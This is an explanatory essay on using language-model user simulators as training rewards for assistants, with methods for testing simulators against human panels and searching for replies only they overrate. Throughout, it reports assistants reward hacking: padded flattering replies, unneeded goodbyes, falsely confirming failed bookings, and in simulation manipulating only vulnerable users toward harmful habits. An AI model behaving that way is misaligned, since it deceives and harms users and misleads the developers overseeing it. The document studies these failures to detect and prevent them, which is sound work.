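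According to Meshi and Goldman, the simulator given only instructions mostly stayed polite and patient with the poor assistant. The other two showed noticeably more frustration and rejected more recommendations, although neither had data from conversations with that assistant. A program trained to distinguish human conversations from simulated ones still recognised nearly all the simulated ones.

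This is a good sign for simulators built from human data, since a model fitted to pleasant conversations might have stayed pleasant whatever happened. It also shows that a simulator can react in the right direction even when it is detectable as an imitation. For a reward source, reacting in the right direction matters more than being undetectable.

Random assignment makes the comparison a treatment effect, so the size of the reaction matters as well as its direction. Suppose satisfaction on a five-point scale came out like this:

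| | People | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good assistant | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Poor assistant | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Difference | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

On the good assistant alone, A looks slightly better than B. But A lowers its rating only a little when an assistant misunderstands the customer. Training on A's ratings would do little to discourage misunderstandings, and could easily make them more common if they came with something A rewards more.

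Holding out assistants is the most important split for training. The users and tasks can stay the same throughout a training run, but the policy has to change, so the simulated rater will end up scoring an assistant that nobody on the panel has seen.

The ConvApparel test covers only part of that risk. Its poor assistant failed in ways any shopper would notice, whereas training pushes an assistant towards replies the rater likes. A simulator could pass the test by showing annoyance at bad search results and still rate a polished but empty reply far too highly. The participants also knew they were testing an experimental prototype, and they weren't spending their own money, so they may have been more forgiving than real customers.

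A developer can make the test more realistic by using versions of its own assistant. It might build the rater from conversations with the version before training, then test it on versions saved after 100, 300 and 1,000 updates in a trial run, collecting new human ratings for each. If the rater's error grows steadily from one version to the next, the developer learns roughly how far training can go before the rater needs new data. This would be expensive because, with the spread of ratings assumed earlier, each version would need ratings from about 465 people to estimate its average to within 0.1 points.

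The comparison should use conversations that the trained versions produce, since a random sample of old ones would mostly contain replies the rater has already seen. Some simulator designs may also cope better with unfamiliar assistants. Naous and colleagues cite *Controllable User Simulation* as evidence that simulators are more robust to assistants missing from their training data when they write private thoughts before each message.

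## Searching for replies that only the simulator rewards

Rating saved versions of an assistant tests a simulated rater only on the replies those versions wrote. The real training run will produce far more replies, and may well produce an unusual kind that the rater badly overrates and the human panel never saw.

Suppose one reply in 10,000 contains a phrase that the simulated rater overrates. If the panel has rated 5,000 replies, the chance that any of them contains the phrase is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%, and one or two examples would barely affect an average. A training run like that of Naous and colleagues, with eight attempts from each of 100,000 starting points, would produce 800,000 replies at one reply per attempt. The phrase would appear in about 80 of them even before training made it more common.

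Good results on ordinary conversations offer little protection. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling assistant on scores from a reward model, which is a model that predicts which replies people will prefer. Here the people were clinical psychologists. The reward model's scores kept rising throughout training, while the assistant's results on a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs of replies to the reward model's training data to teach it not to reward the habits that the assistant had picked up. On test data, the original reward model was right 78.48% of the time and the new one 78.61%. Training on the new one's scores led to the same rise and fall, with mostly different habits. (Language models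 judged the benchmark, so psychologists might not have seen the same decline, but it appeared with more than one judge.)

Tests of realism can also miss a biased simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults, such as forgetting requirements or approving broken work, in a simulator one at a time. One fault made the simulated user favour a particular assistant by excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback. The researchers then applied evaluation methods adapted from three earlier projects, including SimulatorArena. Each project's methods caught only five or six of the ten faults, and none caught the favouritism, although it changed the assistants' scores and ranks. The combined scores were higher for simulators that approved broken work. The researchers' own methods caught all ten faults, but they had designed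 those methods with these faults in mind.

### Running the search

A developer can look for a rater's errors deliberately, by optimizing replies against it before the real training starts:

1. Several hundred people each write an opening message about something they want help with.
2. The assistant writes 64 replies to each message. The developer keeps one at random as the ordinary reply, and the one with the highest simulated rating as the optimized reply.
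3. The simulator rates both replies again, in fresh runs.
4. The developer selects the pairs in which the new simulated rating rose most, plus a random sample of the other pairs.
5. The people who wrote those messages rate both replies, in random order and without knowing how the developer chose them.
6. The developer groups the optimized replies by what they have in common, and counts the cases where the simulated rating rose and people's ratings didn't.

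Step 3 is necessary because the highest of 64 noisy ratings is partly luck, which fresh ratings remove. If the replies were all equally good and the simulator's ratings varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of the 64 ratings would still be about 1.2 points above average.

Someone should also read the optimized replies before step 5, in case any of them are harmful.

Suppose that the search turns up three patterns, with 200 pairs of replies for each:

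| What the optimized replies have in common | Rise in simulated rating | Rise in people's rating |
|---|---|---|
| They announce that the customer now feels understood | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| They confirm the order number | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| They say that a failed booking succeeded | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If the difference between one person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.1, each human figure is uncertain by about 0.15 points. The announcement is an exploit that only the simulator rewards, while confirming the order number is a real improvement. People also like the false confirmation, so its reward isn't a simulator error.

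The developer has to count by pattern because single pairs are too noisy. Even if replies really improved by 0.4 points on average, the person's rating would fail to rise in more than a third of pairs. The developer also needs the random sample from step 4 to see how common exploits are among optimized replies in general. The pairs with the largest rises can't show that, because the developer picked them for being extreme.

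Choosing the best of 64 takes little compute but can only find replies that the current assistant already writes occasionally. A pattern that occurs in one reply per 1,000 will appear in about 6% of batches, or about 31 of 500. A pattern that occurs in one reply per million will probably not appear. A short training run can reach such replies step by step, because each partial success makes the next one more likely. The developer trains a copy of the assistant against the simulator, saves it at intervals, and uses the saved versions' replies in place of the best of 64. This takes more compute, but it can also reveal exploits that take several turns, which no single reply would show.

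Baldo and colleagues automated the grouping of replies, which is tedious by hand. Every five training steps, they gave a large language model 32 recent replies, each marked as above or below the average score for its prompt, and had it describe any undesirable habit that recurred among those above average. This method found 20 such habits in the counselling task, including asking questions with several parts. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a second task, writing short stories, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

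A person who rates a single reply would have no reason to object to one that begins with "Okay" or tells a story about a galactic empire. To catch this kind of exploit, the panel should see several replies from the same assistant.

The search also needs testing. The developer can plant a fault by secretly instructing the simulator to overrate a certain phrase, then check whether the search finds it. If it doesn't, its failure to find other exploits is only weak evidence that there are none. Even a search that passes this test covers only the amount of optimization that the developer tried, and the real training run will probably be longer.

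An easier check is to ask the trained model what the simulator will reward. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports this check in a setting where a language model simulated systems of rules rather than users. The trained model was given 441 pairs of plans, only one of which had earned points in each pair, and couldn't reliably pick the higher-scoring plan. The paper treats this as evidence that the model hadn't simply learned to exploit the simulator. The evidence is weak, because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the model can identify it when asked. The paper's check with people is more convincing. When the simulator had recorded actions from a plan, annotators accepted its interpretation in 79 of 92 judgements.

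### How exploits raise the score

Many exploits change a reply's length, its opening or how warmly it agrees, but not its substance. Others add claims that the rater can't verify, such as that a booking went through. An assistant can also steer the conversation by getting the simulated user to volunteer information or by ending the exchange while the user is still pleased.

Other replies score well only because the rater is a language model. The assistant's reply is part of the model's prompt, so wording that resembles an instruction or a finished evaluation may raise the score. A person would probably just find such wording odd.

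Simulators often reward replies more than people would simply because the replies are long and agreeable. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained small models to predict the next line of an everyday conversation. The judge, a language model with three billion parameters, compared each predicted line with what the person had really said. It awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information. During training, the total rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 for models that wrote out some reasoning first.

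Two people then compared predicted lines with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which. They chose the untrained model's line 36.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it was as good as the real one. They chose the line from a model trained to imitate real lines about 47% of the time. They never chose a line from the models trained on the judge's scores. Those lines were long and over-accommodating, full of needless affirmations and side details. The judge gave such lines high scores even though it was given the right answer, perhaps because a long line is more likely to include everything and the judge didn't deduct points for excess.

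The researchers also tried other criteria, such as matching style, but dropped them because they agreed poorly with human raters. The two they kept presumably agreed better, but the model still learned to exploit them during training.

### A detector as the reward

A developer might hope to avoid bad ratings by rewarding realism instead. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, where they trained the user simulator itself, called UserLM-2.0. The simulator earned part of its reward when a detector, a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones, classified its messages as real.

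With a fixed detector, the simulator reached the maximum within 75 updates, by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. The researchers then tested this simulator and several alternatives with three other detectors. A conversation passed if at least one of them gave it a score of 0.5 or more for being human:

| Reward for sounding natural | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.2% |
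| None | 42.0% |
| Fixed detector | 11.3% |
| Language model rating naturalness from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Language model choosing between a real and a simulated conversation | 24.5% |
| Detector retrained every 25 updates | 71.8% |

A simulator rewarded for fooling a fixed detector was much less natural than one given no reward for naturalness. Retraining the detector worked far better, because each new version could learn from the tricks that had fooled the previous one.

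Even so, 71.8% is only slightly above the starting point, and in the strictest test the simulator became easier to detect after reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained a new detector to recognize each simulator, the average probability it gave to simulated conversations being real fell from 25.3% before reinforcement learning to 9.4% after it. For real conversations, the figure was 96.4%.

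None of these figures come from people. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a similar project, which rewarded simulators with a judge's verdict and also asked 360 people to choose which of two messages, shown in random order, the real user had written. A detector's own scores can't provide this kind of independent check.

Retraining a simulated rater is harder than retraining a detector. Gul and colleagues could retrain their detector on existing real conversations because it only needed more examples of human writing. A simulated rater has to predict what people think of kinds of replies that the assistant has only recently started to write, so each round of retraining needs new human ratings.

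### A second simulator

Testing the trained assistant with a different simulator is much cheaper than recruiting a panel. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues at Baidu, 2026) used a second simulator to show how training can overfit to a simulated customer. The assistants handled service requests such as bookings and orders, and the reward came from comparing the final state of the database with the correct one, so there was no simulated rating to inflate. An assistant could still exploit the simulator through the conversation, for instance by wording a question so that the simulated customer gave an unusually helpful answer.

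The researchers trained two assistants from the same starting model, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer at a different temperature for each. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At 0.1 the simulated customer phrased things in much the same way each time, and at 1.0 its messages varied more.

The assistant that trained with the repetitive customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner. In later tests, its results stayed high when DeepSeek played the customer, but with GPT-4.1 they rose and then fell. On retail tasks, the fall was sharp and began after about 600 to 700 updates. The assistant that trained with the more varied customer earned less reward, but its results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other assistant's.

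Zeng and colleagues call this simulator hacking. That may be right, but they infer it from the curves and don't identify a specific exploit. An assistant that had practised with only one style of customer might struggle with another even if it had never exploited anything. The remedy would be similar in either case, and they suggest adding more variety through personas, interruptions and several underlying models. The comparison also uses GPT-4.1 rather than a human panel, and seems to rest on one training run per setting.

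The result raises a doubt about the paper's main claim. The researchers report that their best assistant completes 79.5% of the tasks in a public benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. That is the same model they had trained it with, although at the higher temperature. Their experiment shows that such a test can miss the problem, so the figure would be more convincing with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

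A second simulator is most informative when its ratings differ from the first's. If training raises the assistant's rating by 0.8 points on the simulator it trained with but by only 0.1 on the second, the assistant may have exploited the first simulator, or the second may not be registering a real improvement. Human ratings are needed to tell which. If both ratings rise by 0.8, the improvement could be real, or the two simulators could share an error, as language models often do.

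Disagreement between simulators can therefore help a developer decide what to show the panel. If the panel can rate 400 pairs of replies, the developer might choose 300 pairs on which the simulators disagree and 100 at random from those on which they agree. Without the random sample, the developer would miss errors that the simulators share.

The developer also has to keep the second simulator out of training. If its ratings are added to the reward, the assistant will start to exploit it too. Saving 20 versions of the assistant and releasing the one the second simulator rates highest has a similar but milder effect. Averaging several simulators in the reward may well make exploitation harder, but the developer then needs another one for testing.

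### Exploits that work on people

The search can also turn up replies that please people for bad reasons. Meta tested this with real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to a message with a heart. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with how often real users gave hearts.

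The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had in the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
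| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Saying "bye" can explain only a little of the 28%. The share of replies containing the word rose by about 2 percentage points, so if each of those replies became twice as likely to earn a heart, the total number of hearts would rise by about 2%. Even that estimate assumes that the word causes the heart, but a user who is about to leave might have given one anyway. Adding a farewell to randomly chosen replies would show whether it earns more hearts.

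So the reward for "bye" may be largely an error in the reward model, and real users were most likely reacting to the more cheerful tone instead. The 28% increase in hearts was real, but the assistant became less helpful by the researchers' measure. A simulated rater that predicted hearts perfectly would have rewarded the same change in tone.

Some of the evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction is that new users who gave hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. But people also return to things that are bad for them. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals.

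More extreme exploits have appeared in simulation. In 2024 experiments, Williams and colleagues trained a small Llama model on feedback from simulated users who were easy to win over. In the booking environment, some versions learned to talk the customer out of the trip after the booking had failed. In another environment, simulated users described a harmful habit, such as drug use, and gave positive feedback when the assistant encouraged it. The assistant started out behaving safely but learned to encourage the habit within a few rounds of training.

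The researchers then made only some users easy to influence and gave the others better judgement. Even when 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged only them, while behaving normally with everyone else. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

A human panel could easily miss this. About nine of its 465 members would belong to that 2%. If the exploit raised those nine people's ratings by 2 points each, the panel's average would rise by only 0.04 points, well within its margin of 0.1. Recruiting vulnerable people to expose them to manipulation would be unethical, so it makes more sense for trained readers to look at transcripts of the assistant talking to simulated vulnerable users.

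These experiments can't show how many real people would respond this way, because Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerability into the simulator's instructions. They argue that a small minority of such people is enough. People may reward agreement, rate advice before they know how it turns out, or not see what the assistant has done on their behalf. Later work with real people supports the milder part of this argument. Kirk and colleagues found more flattery after training on people's ratings, and Meta's assistant became more effusive. Neither case showed an assistant learning to lie to users or to single out vulnerable ones.

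### Copying people's weaknesses or correcting for them

A faithful simulator rates flattery and false confirmations highly, as people do, so passing a fidelity test doesn't make its rating a good measure of wellbeing. The developer has to decide how to account for these human weaknesses in the reward.

One option is to reward whatever people reward. This has some merit, since a developer who overrules users' ratings is claiming to know better than they do. Many people like a cheerful assistant, for example, and that isn't obviously a weakness to correct.

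The case for correcting a rating is strongest when people would change it themselves. Suppose 100 customers give the false flight confirmation a 5. If 95 of them lower the rating once the developer shows them that no booking exists, correcting for the error hardly counts as overruling them. If most of them stand by a high rating for a friendly tone after seeing a plainer version of the same answer, the developer should probably leave that rating alone. Correcting for mood would be easy to justify this way, because few people would say that a reply was worse because they were sad when they read it. Asking whether people would change their rating helps less when someone stands by flattering advice that is harming them.

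A developer who decides to correct for a weakness could build a simulator that doesn't have it, for instance one that dislikes flattery. But then any difference from the panel could be either the intended correction or a mistake, and comparison with people can no longer tell the two apart. It is better to keep the simulated rater faithful and put the correction in the reward:

reward = predicted rating − λ × penalty

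λ sets how much the penalty counts. The developer can then check the predicted rating against the panel and argue about the penalty separately. Baldo and colleagues used a reward of this form, with a penalty for each undesirable habit that a language model found in a reply. Late in training, the counselling assistant averaged 3.84 on the benchmark, compared with 3.39 for the one trained on the reward model's scores alone. The penalties worked in conversations with a simulated patient as well.

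The weakness of simple addition and subtraction is that a high enough rating can outweigh a fault. Suppose that a reward combines helpfulness and predicted hearts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3:

| | Helpfulness | Predicted hearts | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful answer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Cheerful goodbye | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 |

The goodbye wins narrowly. If the developer instead counts hearts only for replies with a helpfulness score of at least 0.7, the goodbye gets no credit for its hearts and loses. Han and colleagues suggest a helpfulness constraint of this kind for future work, because it should allow a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation but not in the middle.

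Corrections can fail in the same way as ratings. Williams and colleagues used language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the assistant learned subtler manipulation that the filter let through. Mixing in safety training improved the models' results on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. A developer who adds a penalty should therefore repeat the search with the corrected reward, and include replies that avoid the penalty without being any better for the user.

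## How much fidelity a reward source needs

No simulated rater matches people exactly, even after a developer has found and penalized its worst errors. In a reward source, the size of the remaining error matters less than how that error changes as training changes the assistant.

### The range of the bias

Let b(π) be the average simulated rating of a policy π minus its average rating from people:

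simulated rating of π = human rating of π + b(π)

The simulated average comes from conversations with simulated users and the human average from conversations with people, so both unrealistic messages and inaccurate ratings can affect b.

Suppose that training finds S, the policy with the highest simulated rating, while people would have rated another policy, H, highest. Since S has at least as high a simulated rating as H,

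human rating of H − human rating of S ≤ b(S) − b(H)

Training on the simulator can therefore lose at most the difference between the largest and smallest b among the policies training can reach. If b is the same for all of them, training finds the one people like best.

| Version of the assistant | Human rating | Simulated rating | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 3.5 | 3.9 | +0.4 |
| Confirms details | 3.9 | 4.3 | +0.4 |
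| Flatters the user | 3.6 | 4.5 | +0.9 |

The range here is 0.5 points. Training on the simulator would select for the flattering version, which people rate 0.3 points below the one that confirms details. A check on today's conversations wouldn't have revealed this. The developer would have found an average error of 0.4 points and perhaps subtracted it. The simulator would then match people exactly on the current assistant but still rate the flattering version highest.

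In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) address the same problem for simulators in general. They propose judging a simulator by its largest error on any policy of interest, which in this notation is the largest absolute value of b(π). They point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that a policy learns to repeat. Their criterion is stricter than a reward source needs, because it also counts an error that is the same for every policy.

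### How selection magnifies error

A developer can't measure b for policies that don't exist yet, but can calculate how bad the error might get. Let e be the error on one reply, meaning its simulated rating minus the average rating people would give it. Let s be the root-mean-square error on the original assistant's replies, which is the square root of the average of e². Finally, let w be the number of times more often the new policy writes a given reply than the original did. Averaging over the original replies,

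average error after the shift = average of (w × e) ≤ √(average of w²) × √(average of e²) = s × √(1 + χ²)

The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. χ² is the chi-square divergence of the new policy from the original, which equals the average of w² minus 1.

The simplest shift is to write n replies and keep the one with the highest simulated rating. If scores are continuous, so that no two replies tie, a reply that outscores a fraction u of the original replies becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as common. Averaging the square of that over all values of u from 0 to 1 gives

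1 + χ² = n² / (2n − 1)

If a simulated user's ratings have a root-mean-square error of 0.3 scale points before selection, their average error on the reply it rates best of 16 could be as large as 0.86 points. This limit is the error before selection multiplied by the square root of n²/(2n − 1), where n is the number of replies. For 16 replies, that square root is √(256/31), or about 2.87.

| Replies to choose from | Factor | Largest average error if s = 0.3 |
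|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 2.87 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 5.68 | 1.70 |

This is a worst case. To reach 0.86, the errors would have to be concentrated in the replies with the highest simulated ratings, at about 1.7 points for the top reply and less than 0.35 for the bottom 90%. A rare phrase that the simulator greatly overrates could produce a pattern like that.

Selection does much less harm if errors are unrelated to quality. Suppose quality and error are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3, and the average error is zero. Choosing the candidate with the highest simulated rating out of 16 then raises the simulated rating by about 1.03 points on average and people's rating by about 0.76, so the simulator overrates the chosen candidate by only about 0.27 points.

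Part of the 0.86 could also be a constant error, which is harmless. If s is instead the standard deviation of the errors, which excludes any constant error, b can change by at most s × √χ², or 0.81 points.

Noise in people's ratings can make s look much larger than it is. Suppose that simulated ratings differ from single human ratings by 0.90 points (root-mean-square), and that different people's ratings of the same reply have a standard deviation of 0.85. Then s is √(0.90² − 0.85²), or about 0.30. A developer who used 0.90 for s would calculate a limit about three times too high.

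Ties weaken selection. If the simulator gives all 16 replies a 4, the developer can only pick one at random, which leaves the policy unchanged. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the usual formula for KL divergence, another measure of the shift, can be far from the exact value. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that such formulas still hold as upper limits for a family of divergences that includes chi-square, so the factors in the table are safe to use when there are ties.

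Reinforcement learning can shift a policy much further than choosing the best of 16 does. Developers usually track the shift with KL divergence, and 1 + χ² is at least e^KL (with KL in natural logarithms). At a KL of 10, the factor is at least e⁵, or about 148, so the limit on the average error would be more than 44 points on a four-point-wide scale. The formula therefore gives no useful limit on the error after a long training run.

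Dann and colleagues' theory has the same problem. In simplified form, if no policy enters any situation more than κ times as often as it occurs in the data, the average error under any policy is at most κ times the average error on the data. When the policy picks the best of 16 replies, κ is 16. If training can reach a kind of reply that the data doesn't contain, κ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Calculations from old conversations can't replace human ratings of these new replies.

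### The overoptimization experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how far an assistant can be optimized against a proxy score before the score stops helping. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model instead. It picked the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized the assistant's replies against each smaller model, either by choosing the best of n replies or by reinforcement learning, and tracked how the large model scored the results.

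The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original assistant, the large model's score followed these formulas:

best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

α reflects how fast the score rises at first, and β how quickly the smaller model's errors take over. In the best-of-n formula the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at d = α/β. Since KL is d squared, the peak comes only a quarter of the way to the point where the assistant is no better than when it started. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

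Random errors like those in the normal example can't explain the fall, because with them the true score keeps rising, only more slowly than the stand-in. Some of the smaller models' errors must therefore have been different, perhaps getting worse among the highest-scoring replies.

Larger reward models and more data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A more capable assistant gained less from the optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL distance from the original assistant. Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original assistant, and found that it worked like stopping the optimization early and didn't improve the true score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

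*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted well for methods that train an assistant directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that the peak gain followed a + b × √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data, varied from 600 to 300,000, and a and b are constants. Each eightfold increase in data therefore adds less than the one before.

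In these experiments, a language model supplied the "true" score. The curves are good evidence that a stand-in score can rise while the "true" score falls, but they don't show how long a developer can safely train on a particular simulated user.

### Fitting the simulator to the policies it will train

To reduce the error where it matters, Dann and colleagues propose training a policy to seek out situations in which the simulator is wrong, collecting real data there, refitting the simulator and repeating. For rewards learned from people, the equivalent is to train an assistant on the current reward model, show people what it does, add their judgments to the data and retrain, so that any exploits the assistant finds are used to improve the reward model.

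The experiments involved physical control tasks. For a pendulum, the method raised the simulator's average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the most sensitive situations from 0.178 to 0.081. A developer who looked only at average error would have rejected the better simulator. In a separate test on four tasks, policies trained only in simulators built this way came close to the best possible results in reality. With simulators built by the usual method, three of the four policies failed.

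These results support the principle, but the researchers leave language models to future work. With a physical simulator, researchers can get a correct answer for each new situation by running the real system, but with a simulated rater they need several people's opinions to get even a noisy answer.

### Equivalence tests

Once people have rated the new policies, a developer can test whether b has stayed nearly constant. The change in b between two versions of an assistant is

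D = simulated gain − human gain

The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), works like the comparison of mood effects but uses a 90% interval instead of the stricter 95%. The simulator passes if the whole interval for D lies within the equivalence margin, between −δ and δ. If the true D is outside the margin, the simulator passes at most 5% of the time.

For a reward source, the natural margin is the smallest gain worth acting on. If a developer wouldn't release a new version for a gain of less than 0.20 points, a change in b of less than 0.20 is too small to matter to the developer. If the simulator passes with this margin and shows a gain of 0.50, the gain among people is probably at least 0.30.

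Other proposals don't tie the margin to a use. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests 0.01 for answers on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.04 points on a five-point scale. With the spread of ratings assumed earlier, a simulator would need at least about 4,100 people per version to pass. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets the margin at a fraction, such as half, of the typical disagreement between human annotators. That is sensible for labelling data, but it makes the test more lenient where people disagree more. This is a problem for a reward source because training can push an assistant further and further towards a simulator's error, whereas disagreement between people tends to average out.

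Developers often run the wrong test, which is to check whether the simulated and human gains differ significantly. A non-significant difference isn't a pass, because a small enough panel will almost never find one. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, separate groups of people rate each version, and there are so many simulated ratings that their noise is negligible:

| People per version | D | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Within a margin of 0.20? |
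|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | −0.17 to 0.97 | No | No |
| 520 | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 | Yes | Yes |

The simulator may be overstating the gain in the first row by nearly a full point, but the panel is too small to confirm or rule this out. There is certainly an error in the last row, though it is too small to matter.

With 520 people per version, a simulator whose true D is zero has about an 80% chance of passing. If the same people rate both versions and their ratings correlate at 0.5, about 260 people give the same chance.

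### Simulators that pass without reacting

An equivalence test can be too easy as well. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that a "simulator" that always predicts no effect will pass whenever the human effect is small and precisely measured. It passes if

size of human effect + 1.645 × its standard error < δ

If the human effect is 0.10, the standard error is 0.05 and the margin is 0.20, the left side is about 0.18. This is below the margin, so this useless simulator passes.

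Shao and colleagues applied the check to GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues used. At a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 of 156 effects, but predicting zero would also have passed on 42 of those 58. A simulator that was as noisy as GPT-4 but didn't react to the conditions would pass on about 61. The 16 effects where GPT-4 passed and predicting zero failed are better evidence for GPT-4, because noise alone would be expected to produce fewer than two.

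They found a similar problem in their own test of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which simulated people who had just learned how many others support action on climate change. It matched the human effect on three of four measures of what people intended to do, and predicting zero would have passed on all three. When they measured what people believed about others' views, the effect was 0.351 standard deviations in people and 0.065 in the simulation. (The researchers decided to emphasize this comparison after seeing the results.)

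A developer should therefore include some changes whose effect on people is well above the margin. The formula needs only the human data, so the developer can check whether a planned test is demanding enough before running the simulator.

### The alternative annotator test

Another approach is to check whether the simulator does at least as well as one more human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed such a test for language models that label data. It needs at least three people who rate the same 50 to 100 items:

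1. Set one person's ratings aside.
2. For each item, check whether the model's rating or that person's is closer to the other people's ratings.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model.
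5. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests.

The model passes if it beats at least half of the people. In nine of the ten datasets Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of six language models passed with at least one type of prompt.

In most panels, different people rate different items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to these panels. It repeatedly draws groups of human ratings, replaces one rating in each group with the model's, and tests whether agreement within the groups falls by more than an allowed amount. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

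Either test could be a quick first check, but passing the original test is only weak evidence that a simulator will work as a reward source. Suppose the simulator gives every reply the same rating, equal to the average across all replies, and between-rater reliability is 0.30, so that 70% of the variation in ratings comes from differences between people rather than between replies. If both sources of variation are normally distributed and many people rate each reply, the constant rating will be closer to the consensus than a randomly chosen person's rating about 63% of the time. The simulator would probably pass, even though an assistant can't learn anything from a reward that never varies. *AltRA-Test* should catch this if its measure of agreement corrects for chance, because a constant rating doesn't reflect any of the differences between replies that people agree on.

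The original test also counts wins regardless of the size of the errors. A simulator that beats people on 90 of 100 replies but overrates the other ten by 3 points passes easily, and training will favour those ten. Both tests need several ratings of each item. For a conversation, only one can come from the user, so the rest must come from outside readers.

### Correcting simulated ratings with human ones

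If the simulator fails, a developer may still be able to use its ratings by combining them with a smaller number from people. Hullman and colleagues describe several methods. In prediction-powered inference, people rate some conversations and the simulator rates those and many more:

estimate = human average − λ × (simulator's average on the conversations people rated − its average on the rest)

The factor λ is larger when the simulator predicts people's ratings well. Suppose people give 500 conversations an average rating of 3.60. The simulator gives the same conversations an average of 3.85 and gives 50,000 others an average of 3.95. The 500 were apparently a little worse than usual, so with λ = 0.4 the estimate rises by 0.4 × (3.95 − 3.85) = 0.04, to 3.64.

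In large samples this estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased, as long as both sets of conversations come from the same population and neither was used to train the simulator. Conversations with simulated users come from a different population, so the 50,000 should be real conversations that nobody rated.

Adding simulated ratings to human ones usually improves precision only slightly. If simulated ratings are unlimited and correlate with people's at r, adding them to n human ratings gives the precision of n/(1 − r²) human ratings. With the correlation of about 0.40 that Naous and colleagues found for single conversations, 500 human ratings become equivalent to about 595. Hullman and colleagues report similar gains in practice. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions.

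Using the model's answers without correction can be much worse, even if the model is accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of items correctly. Because its errors weren't random, estimates based on its labels were off by about 30%, and their 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

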